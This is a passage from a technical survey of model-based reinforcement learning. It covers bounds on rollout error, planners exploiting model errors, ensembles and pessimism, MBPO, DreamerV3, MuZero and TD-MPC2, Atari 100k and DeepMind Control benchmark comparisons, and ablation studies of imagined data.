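The first term comes from starting in states that the old policy reached, and it shrinks as the rollout gets longer. The second comes from the model's error and grows with each step of the rollout. With γ = 0.9, ε_π = 0.05 and e = 0.01, the bound is 10 for k = 0, falls to about 5.1 at k = 16, and returns to 10 by k = 50.

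The formula also shows when a model is worth using. Going from k = 0 to k = 1 lowers the bound only if the model's error e is smaller than the change in the policy, ε_π. If the error is known only on the old data, the analysis has to assume the worst case, e = ε_m + 2ε_π. This is always larger than ε_π, so the recommended rollout length is zero.

Janner and colleagues acknowledge this and justify using a model empirically instead. They trained models on data from one policy, then measured the models' error as the policy changed. The error rose more slowly when the models had more training data, so with enough data e could be small enough to make rollouts worthwhile. The case for short rollouts therefore depends partly on how well neural networks generalised in their experiments.

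The proof also has a gap. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2020) point out in *Meta-Model-Based Meta-Policy Optimization* that the proof treats each imagined state as the end of a rollout of a single length, although the algorithm trains on states from every stage of its rollouts. The version with measured error relies on the same lemma. Their corrected bound, which again uses only the error on old data, grows with every extra step, so it is smallest at k = 1.

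In experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Janner and colleagues got the best results by lengthening rollouts from 1 to 15 steps during training, but keeping them at one step surprisingly preserved much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were less useful even though the model was still fairly accurate, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. Their models were probabilistic and trained by maximum likelihood, so avoiding a squared-error loss is evidently not enough to prevent errors from compounding.

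### Why planners find the errors

Model exploitation is a further problem. A planner searches for the plan with the highest predicted return, and a plan can score highly either because it is good or because the model overestimates its return. The search therefore favors plans whose returns are overestimated.

Suppose a planner compares N equally good plans, and the model's errors in estimating their values are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. On average, the planner overrates the plan that looks best by about 3.2σ when N is 1,000 and by about 4.9σ when N is a million. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) gives the general rule that this overestimate grows roughly as σ√(2 log N). The same upward bias slows plain Q-learning, and decision theorists call it the optimizer's curse.

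If the plans really are equally good, choosing an overrated one does no harm. But if the model's estimates are less accurate for worse plans, the planner can do worse by considering more of them. Suppose one familiar plan is worth 10 and the model predicts this exactly, while every unfamiliar plan is worth 8 and the model's errors about them have a standard deviation of 1. With ten unfamiliar plans, the planner picks the familiar one about four times in five. With 1,000, the best-looking unfamiliar plan appears to be worth about 11.2 on average, so the planner almost always chooses it and gets 8 instead of 10.

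Real models tend to have their largest errors away from the training data, and optimisation pushes towards those regions. *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering design, notes this problem in its own predictive model. *World Models* (2018) reports that an agent trained inside a learned model of a video game can easily find a policy that does well in the model but fails in the real game, usually by visiting states unlike the training data.

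The overrating depends more on the size of the errors than on the number of plans. Doubling σ doubles the overrating, while going from 1,000 plans to the 4 × 10²⁸ ten-step plans of a six-jointed robot raises it to at most 11.5σ under the rule, less than four times as much.

A planner can exploit a model's errors even when the model is accurate on average. If a model scores 999 plans perfectly but overrates the worst plan so much that it ranks first, the planner will choose that plan. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves more generally that a model's predictions can fit the truth arbitrarily well overall while its top choice is the worst available.

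These calculations assume independent errors, but *Search or Scoring?* warns that the errors of real planners depend on the action and do not average zero. Such errors can reduce or increase exploitation. If a model underrates every reward by 0.1, all its values at γ = 0.9 are too low by 1, but the ranking of policies is unchanged. Errors that vary with the action can instead steer the planner towards an overrated plan.

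Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested how well a learned model ranks policies. They trained 45 policies on each of two simulated tasks, one running and one walking, fitted a model to half a million samples, and compared 500-step rollouts in the model with real episodes. The model ranked about 2% of policy pairs in the wrong order on the running task and about 10% on the walking task. On the walking task, choosing from 32 candidates instead of 8 widened the gap between the chosen policy and the best candidate, as the optimizer's curse predicts. The gap did not widen on the running task, where choices made with the model were already nearly perfect.

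They then trained ten policies per task for 500 more updates inside the fixed model. Real returns fell by an average of 22 on the running task, where the original policies had scored between 40 and 116, and by 29 on the walking task, where they had scored between 24 and 171. Predicted returns didn't rise on average, although exploitation should raise them while real returns fall. Training in a wrong model can therefore damage a policy in ways other than exploitation. Janner and colleagues found that with short rollouts, returns in the model tended to be lower than real ones, whereas exploitation would make them higher.

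### Ensembles

The usual defence is to train an ensemble of models, each on a different random resample of the data. Their predictions tend to agree where data is plentiful and disagree where it is scarce, so the disagreement gives a rough estimate of σ. Janner and colleagues also pick a model from the ensemble at random for each imagined step, which makes it harder for a policy to exploit one model's errors.

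An ensemble of five models needs about five times the computation to train, and it detects only errors that differ between its members. If the corridor robot has never moved left in cell 1, for example, all five models may wrongly predict that there is a cell 0 beyond the wall. Averaging the models' predictions reduces the standard deviation of independent errors by a factor of 2.2, but it does not reduce an error that all five share.

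### Pessimism

A pessimistic learner subtracts a penalty proportional to the ensemble's disagreement from the predicted reward. A stricter version considers every model consistent with the data and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models. In the example with 1,000 unfamiliar plans, subtracting two standard deviations from each plan's estimated return lowers the highest estimate to about 9.2 on average, and the planner chooses the familiar plan about 97% of the time.

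Pessimism also makes a learner pass up good actions that it knows little about. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. The log contains only plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the learner always chooses the first machine, even if the second pays out every time.

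Their alternative is to train a policy whose actions depend on what has happened so far and that does well on average across the ensemble. It briefly tries the second machine, then keeps playing whichever machine seems better. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, a policy that tries it ten times first wins about 90 of 100 plays, while the pessimistic policy wins 50. If the second machine pays out 10% of the time, the policy that tries it wins about four fewer plays than the pessimistic one. On a physical robot, however, one bad try might break something.

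The case for pessimism is weaker when the agent can collect more data. An online learner that overrates a state will visit it, and the new samples will correct the model. Luo and colleagues describe an algorithm, R-MAX, that overrates states deliberately. It assumes that any action it has not tried often enough earns the maximum reward, so planning leads the agent to explore. A pessimistic online learner might never collect the samples that would show it was wrong.

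### Shorter planning horizons

A learner can also rely on the model for fewer steps. It might plan with a smaller discount factor. With a 1% model error, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 cuts the tight bound on the planner's loss from 99.5 out of 100 to 1.65 out of 10. But the planner then gives little weight to rewards that come much later. If the corridor robot plans only three steps ahead from cell 1, its plan can't reach the charger, which is four steps away, so it has no reason to prefer right to left.

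Most learners deal with this by adding a critic's estimate at the end of the rollout:

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r̂_{H−1} + γᴴQ(s_H, a_H)

Ending a model rollout early with a critic's value estimate replaces some of the model's error with the critic's. At γ = 0.99, the critic's estimate has a weight of 0.95 after five steps and 0.13 after 200. Ni and colleagues found that without pessimism, offline learners with short rollouts failed because their critics greatly overestimated the value of actions missing from the logged data. Longer rollouts reduced this overestimation by giving the critic less weight.

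Their method often runs rollouts of 64 to 512 steps and stops a rollout when the models in the ensemble disagree too much. Across 33 offline datasets, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven. It performed best on low-quality data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage.

This seems to conflict with Janner and colleagues' results on Hopper, where 200-step rollouts did worse than short ones. But their learner was online, so new samples could correct its critic, and its rollouts had a fixed length regardless of how uncertain the model was. Other methods also vary the rollout length. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) adapts it to the model's uncertainty, and *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a separate function to predict how much error will build up from each state.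 These methods can use long rollouts where the model is reliable, but they depend on a good estimate of its error, which is hardest to obtain in states unlike the training data.

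## Benchmark experiments: how world-model agents work and how many samples they use

Modern agents use a learned model in three main ways. MBPO trains a model-free learner on very short rollouts from the model. DreamerV3 trains its policy inside the model on 15-step rollouts in a compact latent space. MuZero, EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 use the model to search for a good action before each step. All of these agents need far fewer samples than PPO on standard benchmarks, but the best model-free agents do too.

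### MBPO: short rollouts for an off-policy learner

Janner and colleagues' model-based policy optimization (MBPO) combines branched rollouts with soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method for continuous actions that Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018.

SAC is an off-policy actor-critic method with two critics, Q₁ and Q₂. For each step (s, a, r, s′) in its replay buffer, it draws a fresh action a′ from the current policy and moves both critics towards the target

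r + γ[min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′)) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

The last term is a bonus for unpredictable actions, which keeps the policy exploring, and α sets its size. Taking the smaller of the two critics' estimates counteracts the upward bias that comes from using noisy estimates to choose actions. If the critics give 10.4 and 9.8, the target uses 9.8. SAC then shifts the policy towards actions with higher Q-values, using the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action.

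Because SAC is off-policy, it can learn from a model's predictions as easily as from old samples. MBPO repeats four steps:

1. Take real steps with the current policy and store them.
2. From time to time, refit an ensemble of seven networks to all the real data. Each network predicts a mean and a variance for the next state and reward.
3. Generate branched rollouts of k steps, switching at random between the networks.
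4. Run SAC updates on the imagined steps.

For every step in the environment, MBPO starts about 400 rollouts in its learned model and, on most tasks, makes 20 to 40 policy updates, compared with one for standard SAC. Janner and colleagues found that on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO did as well after 300,000 samples as SAC did after 3 million. MBPO differs from SAC both in using a model and in making more updates per step, and later researchers tested the effects of these two changes separately.

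### DreamerV3: practising in latent imagination

DreamerV3 learns a compact latent state and trains its policy in that latent space, so policy training doesn't require generating images. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues applied it to more than 150 tasks in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) and published an updated account in *Nature*, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025).

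An encoder compresses each 64 by 64 colour image into z, a set of 32 discrete variables, each with 64 possible values in the default model size. The image takes 98,304 bits to store, while z can hold at most 192. A recurrent network keeps a memory, h, and updates it at each step from the previous h, z and action. The memory is much larger than z and can hold information that a single image lacks, such as which way a ball is moving. Together, h and z form the latent state.

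Several small networks make predictions from this state. The dynamics predictor estimates the next z from h, before the encoder processes the next image. Others predict the reward, whether the episode will continue, and the image.

The learner trains these parts together on stored sequences of 64 steps. It penalises errors in the predicted image, reward and continuation, as well as the KL divergence between the predicted distribution of z and the encoder's. It also pushes the encoder, with a tenth of the weight, towards values of z that are easier to predict. The encoder could make z trivial to predict by discarding all information about the image, so the learner ignores any KL divergence below about 1.44 bits.

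To train the policy, the learner starts a rollout from every latent state in the batch. Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte (2026), in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure. The actor, which is the policy network, picks an action, the dynamics predictor supplies the next z, and the process continues for 15 steps. The learner combines the predicted rewards with a critic's estimates, much as generalized advantage estimation does, to get an imagined return R for each step. It then updates the actor in the direction

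(R − V(s)) ∇log π(a | s)

with a small bonus for randomness. This is REINFORCE with the critic as a baseline. The estimator is as noisy as ever, but DreamerV3 averages out the noise over imagined steps, which cost computing time instead of samples.

On the Atari 100k benchmark, DreamerV3 replays each real step 128 times on average, and each replay starts a 15-step rollout in its world model. The agent therefore generates 1,920 imagined steps for every real one, or 192 million over a full run of 100,000 actions.

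DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of γ = 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps. If rewards arrive evenly, the 15 imagined steps cover only about 4% of the discounted return, and the critic has to estimate the rest. The actor learns only from imagined steps, but the critic also trains on real sequences from the replay buffer, which are given a lower weight.

Much of the rest of DreamerV3's design lets one set of hyperparameters work across tasks with very different reward sizes. The critic and the reward predictor use a logarithmic scale on which a reward of 1 becomes 0.69 and a reward of 1,000 becomes 6.9. When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor without planning ahead.

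### MuZero and EfficientZero: searching a tree

MuZero (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) uses its model to choose actions. One network turns recent screens into a latent state. A second predicts the next latent state and the reward from a latent state and an action. A third estimates the value of a latent state and gives each action a prior probability P.

Before acting, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts at the current state and moves down the tree, choosing at every point the action with the highest

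Q(s, a) + c P(a | s) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average return from earlier simulations after that action, N is the visit count, and c controls exploration. The second term favours actions that have high probability under the policy network but that the search has rarely tried. At a leaf of the tree, MuZero calls the model once to add a new state, estimates its value, and updates the averages along the path.

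On Atari, MuZero runs 50 simulations to choose each action. If 30 of them begin with "left", 15 with "right" and 5 with "fire", the search gives these actions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. This is usually a better policy than the policy network's own, so MuZero trains the network to match it, which gives later searches better priors. MuZero trains the model by running it forward five steps from a stored state, with each step starting from the state predicted by the last, and comparing the predicted rewards, values and policies with targets from the real episode and the search.

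*Learning Transformer-Based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (Burchi and Timofte, 2025) describes MuZero's model as predicting only the quantities relevant to planning, so it doesn't have to reproduce the screen. The model can leave out a decorative background, but it also leaves out useful information when rewards are rare. MuZero would probably do poorly on the combination lock described earlier, for the same reason a deep Q-learner does.

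Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero (2021) adapts MuZero to small amounts of data. Its most important addition is a consistency loss, which trains the model to predict the latent state that the encoder produces from the actual next screen. This provides a training signal from every sample, even those without a reward. EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the exact step on which each reward arrives. When it learns values from old episodes, it uses real rewards from fewer steps, because an outdated policy chose the actions in them.

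### TD-MPC2: planning with continuous actions

A tree search is awkward when an action is a list of motor torques, because there are infinitely many to try. TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang published in 2024, uses model-predictive control in a latent space. At each step it does the following:

1. Draw 512 action sequences, each three steps long. A policy network proposes a few, and the rest are random variations on the current plan.
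2. Run each sequence through the model and score it by its predicted rewards plus a critic's estimate of the value after the third step.
3. Move the plan towards the 64 best sequences and narrow the random variation.
4. After six rounds, carry out the first action.

Planning takes 9,216 predicted steps per real action. Because the rollouts are short, the plan depends heavily on the critic. TD-MPC2 trains its model to predict rewards, values and the next latent state, and like MuZero it has no image decoder.

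### The Atari 100k record

Atari 100k gives an agent 100,000 actions in each of 26 video games. The emulator repeats each action for four frames, so this is 400,000 frames, or about 1.85 hours of play. Points mean different things in different games, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) gives the formula:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

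On the human-normalized scale, a random policy gets 0% and the human reference player gets 100%. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the usual reference scores. In Boxing, random play scores 0.1 and the human scores 12.1, so DreamerV3's 82 points count as 683%. In Seaquest, the human scores 42,054.7, and DreamerV3's 962 points count as 2%.

PPO learns very little in two hours of play. In Hafner and colleagues' tests, its mean score was 11% and its median 2%. SimPLe, which Kaiser and colleagues introduced with the benchmark in 2019, also trains its policy with PPO, but on screens that a model predicts pixel by pixel. Its mean score was 33% and its median 13%.

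EfficientZero made a much larger gain in 2021, reaching a mean of 190% and a median of 109%. Its successor, EfficientZero V2 (2024), reached about 243% and 129%. Other agents learn their policies from experience simulated by the world model instead of searching. IRIS and TWM predict what happens next with transformers, the type of network used in language models. DIAMOND generates each predicted screen with a diffusion model, the technique used in many image generators.

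In 2025 two agents of this kind raised both the mean and the median. Burchi and Timofte's TWISTER trains a transformer to predict features up to ten steps ahead, because consecutive frames are so similar that predicting only the next one is too easy. It reached a mean of 162% and a median of 77%. *DyMoDreamer*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, gave DreamerV3 an extra input that shows only the parts of the screen that have just changed, such as a moving ball. This raised the mean from 125% to 157% and the median from 49% to 71%.

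In *From Observations to Events* (2026), Peng, Li and colleagues train existing world models to predict noticeable changes as well as observations, and report improvements of 10% to 45% over the original agents on Atari 100k and other benchmarks. In *JEDI* (2026), Lim, Shah and colleagues run a diffusion model in latent space. Their agent has a mean score similar to DIAMOND's but takes 38 hours to train instead of 98.

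### A model-free agent near the top

Schwarzer and colleagues' BBF (2023), short for "Bigger, Better, Faster", reached a mean of about 225% and a median of about 92% without planning or training on imagined steps. BBF is a Q-learner with a replay buffer and a much larger network than earlier Q-learners for Atari, and it makes eight updates per action. Reusing data this much would normally make the network overfit its early data, so BBF regularly resets part of its weights and relearns from the buffer. It also begins with a short effective horizon and lengthens it during training.

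Like SPR, an earlier model-free agent, BBF trains its network to predict its own future latent states. This lets the network learn from each transition even when there is no reward, much as EfficientZero's consistency loss does. BBF, MR.Q and the more recent *NASDAQ* (2026) use such predictions only to learn better features, so all three count as model-free here.

| Agent | How it uses a model | Mean | Median | GPU-days per game |
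|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 11% | 2% | – |
| SimPLe (2019) | Trains policy on predicted screens | 33% | 13% | 5.0 |
| SPR (2020) | Only to learn features | 62% | 40% | 0.1 |
| EfficientZero (2021) | Tree search | 190% | 109% | 0.6 |
| IRIS (2022) | Trains policy on predicted screens | 105% | 29% | 3.5 |
| TWM (2023) | Trains policy in latent space | 96% | 51% | 0.4 |
| DreamerV3 (2023) | Trains policy in latent space | 125% | 49% | 0.1 |
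| BBF (2023) | Only to learn features | 225% | 92% | – |
| DIAMOND (2024) | Trains policy on predicted screens | 146% | 37% | 4.1 |
| EfficientZero V2 (2024) | Tree search | 243% | 129% | – |
| TWISTER (2025) | Trains policy in latent space | 162% | 77% | – |
| DyMoDreamer (2025) | Trains policy in latent space | 157% | 71% | 0.2 |

(Computing times are for one Nvidia A100 processor, except DyMoDreamer's, which is for an RTX 4090.)

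BBF outscores every agent in the table that trains its policy in imagination. Papers about world models often leave this out. TWISTER's score is a record only among model-based agents that don't use look-ahead search. Burchi and Timofte describe it as a record among leading methods without such search, a group that includes BBF. Zhang and colleagues state that they excluded BBF and EfficientZero because they aimed to improve world models.

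So an agent can learn well from 100,000 actions without imagined experience, provided it reuses its samples heavily and learns to predict what comes next. The search-based agents still have the highest medians, which suggests planning may help, but they differ from BBF in many other ways.

### Why the mean and the median differ

DreamerV3's mean score is 125%, but it beats the human reference in only seven of the 26 games. Four games (Boxing, Krull, Up N Down and Crazy Climber) account for 62% of its total score, and its mean over the other 22 is 56%. Its median score of 49% is halfway between its scores on Pong and Battle Zone.

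The mean is so sensitive to these games because human-normalised scores have no upper limit and the human did only slightly better than random play in some of them. One extra point in Boxing would raise DreamerV3's mean nearly four times as much as doubling its Seaquest score would.

DIAMOND has a higher mean than DreamerV3 but a lower median, so which agent looks better depends on the statistic used. The median ignores how far scores are above or below the middle, so it would not change if DreamerV3 dropped to random play in the 12 games where it does worst. Many researchers therefore also report the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the results and averages the rest. Lim and colleagues add a harmonic mean, which gives more weight to improvements in games that an agent still plays badly.

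### Simulated bodies

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated body-control tasks, each scored from 0 to 1,000. Hafner and colleagues gave each agent 500,000 environment steps on 18 of these tasks, with joint readings as input. PPO averaged 215, DreamerV3 averaged 754, and D4PG, a model-free actor-critic with a replay buffer, averaged 733. With camera images as input and a million steps per agent, the averages over 20 tasks were 206 for PPO, 786 for DreamerV3, and 705 for DrQ-v2, a model-free agent that trains on randomly shifted copies of its images.

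Most of the gap in these results is between PPO and agents that reuse old samples. When the inputs are joint readings, DreamerV3 is only 3% ahead of the best model-free agent, and D4PG does better than DreamerV3 on several tasks, including balancing a pole. When the inputs are images, DreamerV3's lead is larger, at about 11%.

### What happens with abundant data

The older Atari benchmark allows 200 million frames per game, or 50 million actions. With this much data, PPO's median score over 57 games is 180%, MuZero's is 693% and DreamerV3's is 830%. PPO therefore improves greatly with more data but still scores well below the other two.

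Hafner and colleagues' tables also allow a rough comparison between DreamerV3 after two hours of play and PPO after 500 times as much play. PPO scores higher in 24 of the 26 games, but by only 8% in Crazy Climber and 13% in Krull. DreamerV3 scores higher in Frostbite, with 3,377 points to 1,123, and in Private Eye. The comparison somewhat favours DreamerV3, because PPO's longer test sometimes repeats the agent's previous action at random, which makes the games harder.

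At least one model-free agent is stronger than PPO at this scale. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tested a model-free agent called Wayfarer on ten games chosen because progress on them had been slow. Wayfarer learns "options", which are reusable skills such as climbing down a ladder, and treats each one as a single action. After 200 million frames it matched DreamerV3 overall, with a median of 69%, and beat the Q-learners Rainbow and IQN. Wayfarer played one copy of each game, whereas DreamerV3 collects data from 16 copies at once.

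In an ablation at 100 million frames, Wayfarer's median score was 2.5 times as high when it learned options as when it did not. These games require long sequences of correct actions before any reward. In Private Eye, an agent needs about 600 correct decisions in a row to reach an important item, and one of Wayfarer's options learned to reach it by itself. Better exploration can apparently make up for the lack of a world model in such games.

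On DMLab, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional mazes and rooms, DreamerV3 averaged 71% of human performance after 100 million steps, with each task's score capped at 100%. IMPALA, a model-free agent designed to run on many machines at once, averaged 31% after the same number of steps, 66% after a billion and 85% after 10 billion. DreamerV3 therefore needed less than a tenth of IMPALA's data to reach a similar score, but nobody ran it for 10 billion steps, so these results don't show which agent would eventually do better.

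On ProcGen, where game levels vary at random, the lead nearly disappears. After 50 million frames, DreamerV3 scored 66.0 and PPG, a tuned model-free relative of PPO, scored 64.9. The 2023 DreamerV3 result comes from a single run per game, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

When data is abundant, world-model agents show their clearest advantage over model-free baselines in Minecraft. The task was to find a diamond, which requires eleven earlier items such as a furnace and an iron pickaxe. The agent earned 1 point the first time it got each item in an episode. All ten DreamerV3 runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, and no run of PPO, IMPALA or Rainbow found any. At the end of training, DreamerV3 still found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Hafner and colleagues made blocks break faster than in the normal game, because a random policy would almost never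 hold down the button long enough to break one.

### The cost in computing time

Agents with similar scores on Atari 100k can differ greatly in computing time. IRIS takes about 35 times as long as DreamerV3 and has lower mean and median scores. DIAMOND takes about 40 times as long as DreamerV3 and has a higher mean but a lower median. IRIS and DIAMOND predict full images and train their policies on them, while DreamerV3 trains its policy in its latent space. These timings are rough, since Lim and colleagues list 168 hours for IRIS and Hafner and colleagues give 84 hours on the same type of processor.

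When samples are easy to collect, PPO's speed can outweigh its sample inefficiency. Hafner and colleagues found that PPO ran about ten times as fast as DreamerV3 at the replay setting they used for long Atari runs, unless the game was the bottleneck. DreamerV3 needed 7.7 days for 200 million frames, so PPO would have needed less than a day. They also note that the two methods take similar time when both train on each sample equally often, so most of DreamerV3's extra time at that setting comes from reusing data.

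Search can cost more still. TD-MPC2 took 1.3 days to train on control tasks with joint readings and 8.0 days with images.

Sample complexity also depends on how much computation the designers use. Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 in six sizes, from 12 million to 400 million parameters, on two tasks. Larger models and more updates per sample both raised scores and reduced the number of samples needed.

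### Why these scores cannot isolate the effect of a model

DreamerV3 and PPO differ in much more than the world model. PPO trains on each batch three times and then discards it, while DreamerV3 replays each Atari 100k sample 128 times. DreamerV3 also has 200 million parameters by default. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap. An agent's name can also refer to several versions. Lim and colleagues list DreamerV3 with 18 million parameters, apparently from an earlier version of the experiments.

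The experimental rules also vary between agents. EfficientZero used higher-resolution images than the original benchmark, restarted games early to make its data more varied, and used information about lost lives. DreamerV3 did none of these things, and Hafner and colleagues say these changes make EfficientZero difficult to compare with the other agents.

Some researchers also tune their agents on the games they report. IRIS has a special exploration setting for Freeway, a game in which DreamerV3 scored zero, and IRIS's success there adds about four points to its mean. Lim and colleagues trained JEDI with two batch sizes and reported the better result for each game, which tends to raise the score even if neither setting is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) warns that small implementation choices can decide whether an algorithm works at all. For example,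 Hafner and colleagues found that TD-MPC2's code randomly alters the training images, a step that is crucial to its results but that its paper doesn't mention.

Chance also makes the scores uncertain, because researchers often run each game only five times. SPR's Bank Heist score is 345 in Hafner and colleagues' table but 180 in *NASDAQ*'s, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 34 to 432. Averaging over 26 games reduces this noise, but a lead of a few points, such as TWISTER's over DyMoDreamer, is weak evidence that one method is better.

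Atari 100k games are unusually easy to model in one respect, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Lim and colleagues compared JEDI with DreamerV3 on three games in which each action lasted a random two to six frames, and JEDI consistently did better. A ranking based on predictable games may therefore not hold in environments with more randomness.

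## Experiments that add or remove the learned model

Switching off an agent's model and changing nothing else is a more direct way to measure what the model contributes. MBPO suits this test because it is SAC without the model-generated steps. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) compared the two on two sets of simulated bodies. The model helped on the first set, but on the second it often stopped the agent from learning at all.

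### MBPO with and without imagined steps

The first set was six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the benchmark on which Janner and colleagues had shown that MBPO greatly reduced the number of samples needed. The second was 15 of the harder tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC). Both benchmarks run on the same physics engine and include similar bodies, such as a one-legged hopper and a humanoid. Each agent trained six times on each task. MBPO used one-step rollouts, and model-generated steps made up 95% of each 256-step training batch, leaving about 13 real steps.

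The two agents shared the same networks and settings. The published settings list 20 updates per real step for both, although one passage describes SAC as making only one. The discrepancy matters because extra updates can reduce the number of real samples an agent needs, even without a model. If both agents made 20 updates, the imagined steps were the only difference between them.

In Gym, MBPO matched or beat SAC on all six tasks. In DMC, it matched SAC on some tasks and learned more slowly on others, and on six of the 15 it never did better than an untrained policy. (In a later paper, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil count seven such tasks: three with a humanoid, two with a four-legged robot and two with a hopper.) MBPO had about a thousand citations by then, but they found only two earlier studies that had tried it in DMC. Running time may be one reason. They estimate that the original code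 would have needed 104 days on one graphics processor for the six failing tasks, while their faster version took about four.

Aligned Latent Models (ALM), a second Dyna-style method, failed in the same way, so the problem was not peculiar to SAC. ALM predicts in a latent space and explores by adding noise to a deterministic policy. When the researchers removed the imagined steps and trained the policy on real steps alone, it learned well on the six tasks. The full ALM made no progress on any of them.

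### The search for a cause

An inaccurate model was a likely explanation for the failures, so Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the model's error as a percentage of the size of the true next state and reward. On this scale, a model that always predicts zero has an error of exactly 100%. In all six Gym tasks, the error fell well below 25%. In the six failing DMC tasks it settled above 25%, and in the hopper tasks it stayed above 100%, even on the model's own training data.

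More imagined data also reduced performance. On humanoid-stand, where the humanoid only has to stand up and stay standing, even a small share of imagined steps badly reduced the final score.

The researchers then replaced the learned model with the simulator, which they modified to start from any stored state. With this perfect model, MBPO could learn on tasks where it had failed. But on four of the six tasks they tried, it still did not reliably beat SAC.

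The remaining possible explanation was the training process. Networks that train heavily on changing data can lose their ability to learn, and periodically resetting their weights often restores it. Resetting the world model made no difference. Resetting the policy and critic lifted MBPO above ordinary SAC on both four-legged tasks and helped somewhat on humanoid-walk, but SAC with the same resets did even better on most tasks.

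Tuning did not help either. The researchers tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs, varying the model's size, learning rate, retraining frequency and number of imagined steps. The best run on hopper-stand briefly reached a score of 93 and then collapsed, while SAC averaged 300 after the same 50,000 steps. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil concluded that the gap between the two benchmarks was fundamental and that modern techniques could not close it, though they said they were not disputing the Dyna idea itself.

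### Two repairs

Within a year, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil had closed most of the gap. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), they traced the collapse to two details of how MBPO trains its model.

One experiment separated the model from the policy by training MBPO's model on experience already collected with SAC, added a little at a time, so a failing policy could not spoil the data. On humanoid-stand, the model predicted rewards close to zero even though the real rewards were much higher.

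The cause was a mismatch of scale between the reward and the changes in the state. MBPO's networks predict both together, so errors in larger quantities add more to the loss. Suppose a joint's speed changes by 10 units and the reward is 0.5. Under a squared-error loss, a 10% error in the change in speed adds 1, while predicting a reward of zero adds only 0.25. When the state contains dozens of such quantities, the reward error is a small part of the loss, so training puts little weight on reducing it. MBPO's loss also adjusts for the uncertainty the networks predict, but this did not prevent the problem. DMC rewards always lie between 0 and 1, whereas Gym does not normalise its rewards, which may be why the flaw did not show up in Gym.

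Because 95% of its training data came from the learned model, the critic learned that almost nothing earned a reward. In some tasks its value estimates fell to around −100 million. Rescaling the reward and each part of the state to a similar spread before training let MBPO make progress on humanoid-stand for the first time, though it still did worse than SAC.

The second detail was that MBPO predicts the change in state instead of the next state. If a knee moves from 30 degrees to 31, the target is +1. This is common practice, because most quantities change little in one step and the network doesn't have to relearn the whole state. But on humanoid-stand, the networks' predicted uncertainty about these changes was far higher than on a Gym walking task. When the researchers trained the networks to predict the next state directly, the predicted uncertainty fell sharply.

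Part of that fall may come from the change of units. If a quantity varies by 10 overall but by only 1 per step, an error of 0.5 is a twentieth of the overall spread but half the typical change. The scores are better evidence, and the researchers measured them for all four combinations of the two repairs on the seven failing tasks. Rescaling alone brought modest gains, and direct prediction alone left the agent close to random. With both, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks and kept its good results on the six Gym tasks.

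The repaired agent still failed on the two hopper tasks. The hopper's foot has a contact sensor whose reading jumps when the foot touches the ground. MBPO's networks represent each prediction as a normal distribution, which fits such jumps badly. When the researchers removed the sensor, the agent matched SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop.

They also tested M2AC and MACURA, two methods derived from MBPO that use disagreement within the ensemble to screen out unreliable predictions. Both failed on humanoid-stand but recovered with the repairs. The methods probably failed because every network in the ensemble had the same badly scaled targets, so the networks' errors caused little disagreement.

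### How much of the first conclusion survives

For five of the seven tasks, the gap was not fundamental. None of the 441 tuning runs had varied the scaling of the targets or the choice between predicting states and predicting changes, so they all shared the same flaw and were weak evidence that the method could not work.

Some of the first paper's results still stand. The repairs do not explain why MBPO failed to beat SAC on four tasks even with a perfect model. The follow-up also compares MBPO with ordinary SAC, without the periodic resets that worked so well in the first paper, so the repaired MBPO might still lose to a well-tuned model-free agent.

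The two papers also show how hard it is to generalize from a single implementation. The first paper's results alone would have looked like strong evidence against imagined data, but tests limited to Gym would have shown that it consistently helped.

### Replay against a learned model

The perfect-model result fits an argument van Hasselt and colleagues had made in 2019. Replay already matches a perfect model at stored states and actions, so they expected an imperfect model would not beat replay if the learner used the model only to take one step from stored states.

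MBPO's results in Gym are a counterexample, since MBPO did this and still beat SAC. One difference is that MBPO uses its model to predict the outcomes of actions its current policy would take, and the buffer may not contain those outcomes.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also showed that one-step imagined updates can make learning unstable, even with a perfect model. In their example, the learner estimates the values of two states as w and 2w. Each step leads to either state with equal probability. All rewards are zero, so the correct value of w is 0. With γ = 0.99, the target for both states is 0.99 times the average of w and 2w, or 1.485w. If w is positive, updates at the first state raise it and updates at the second lower it.

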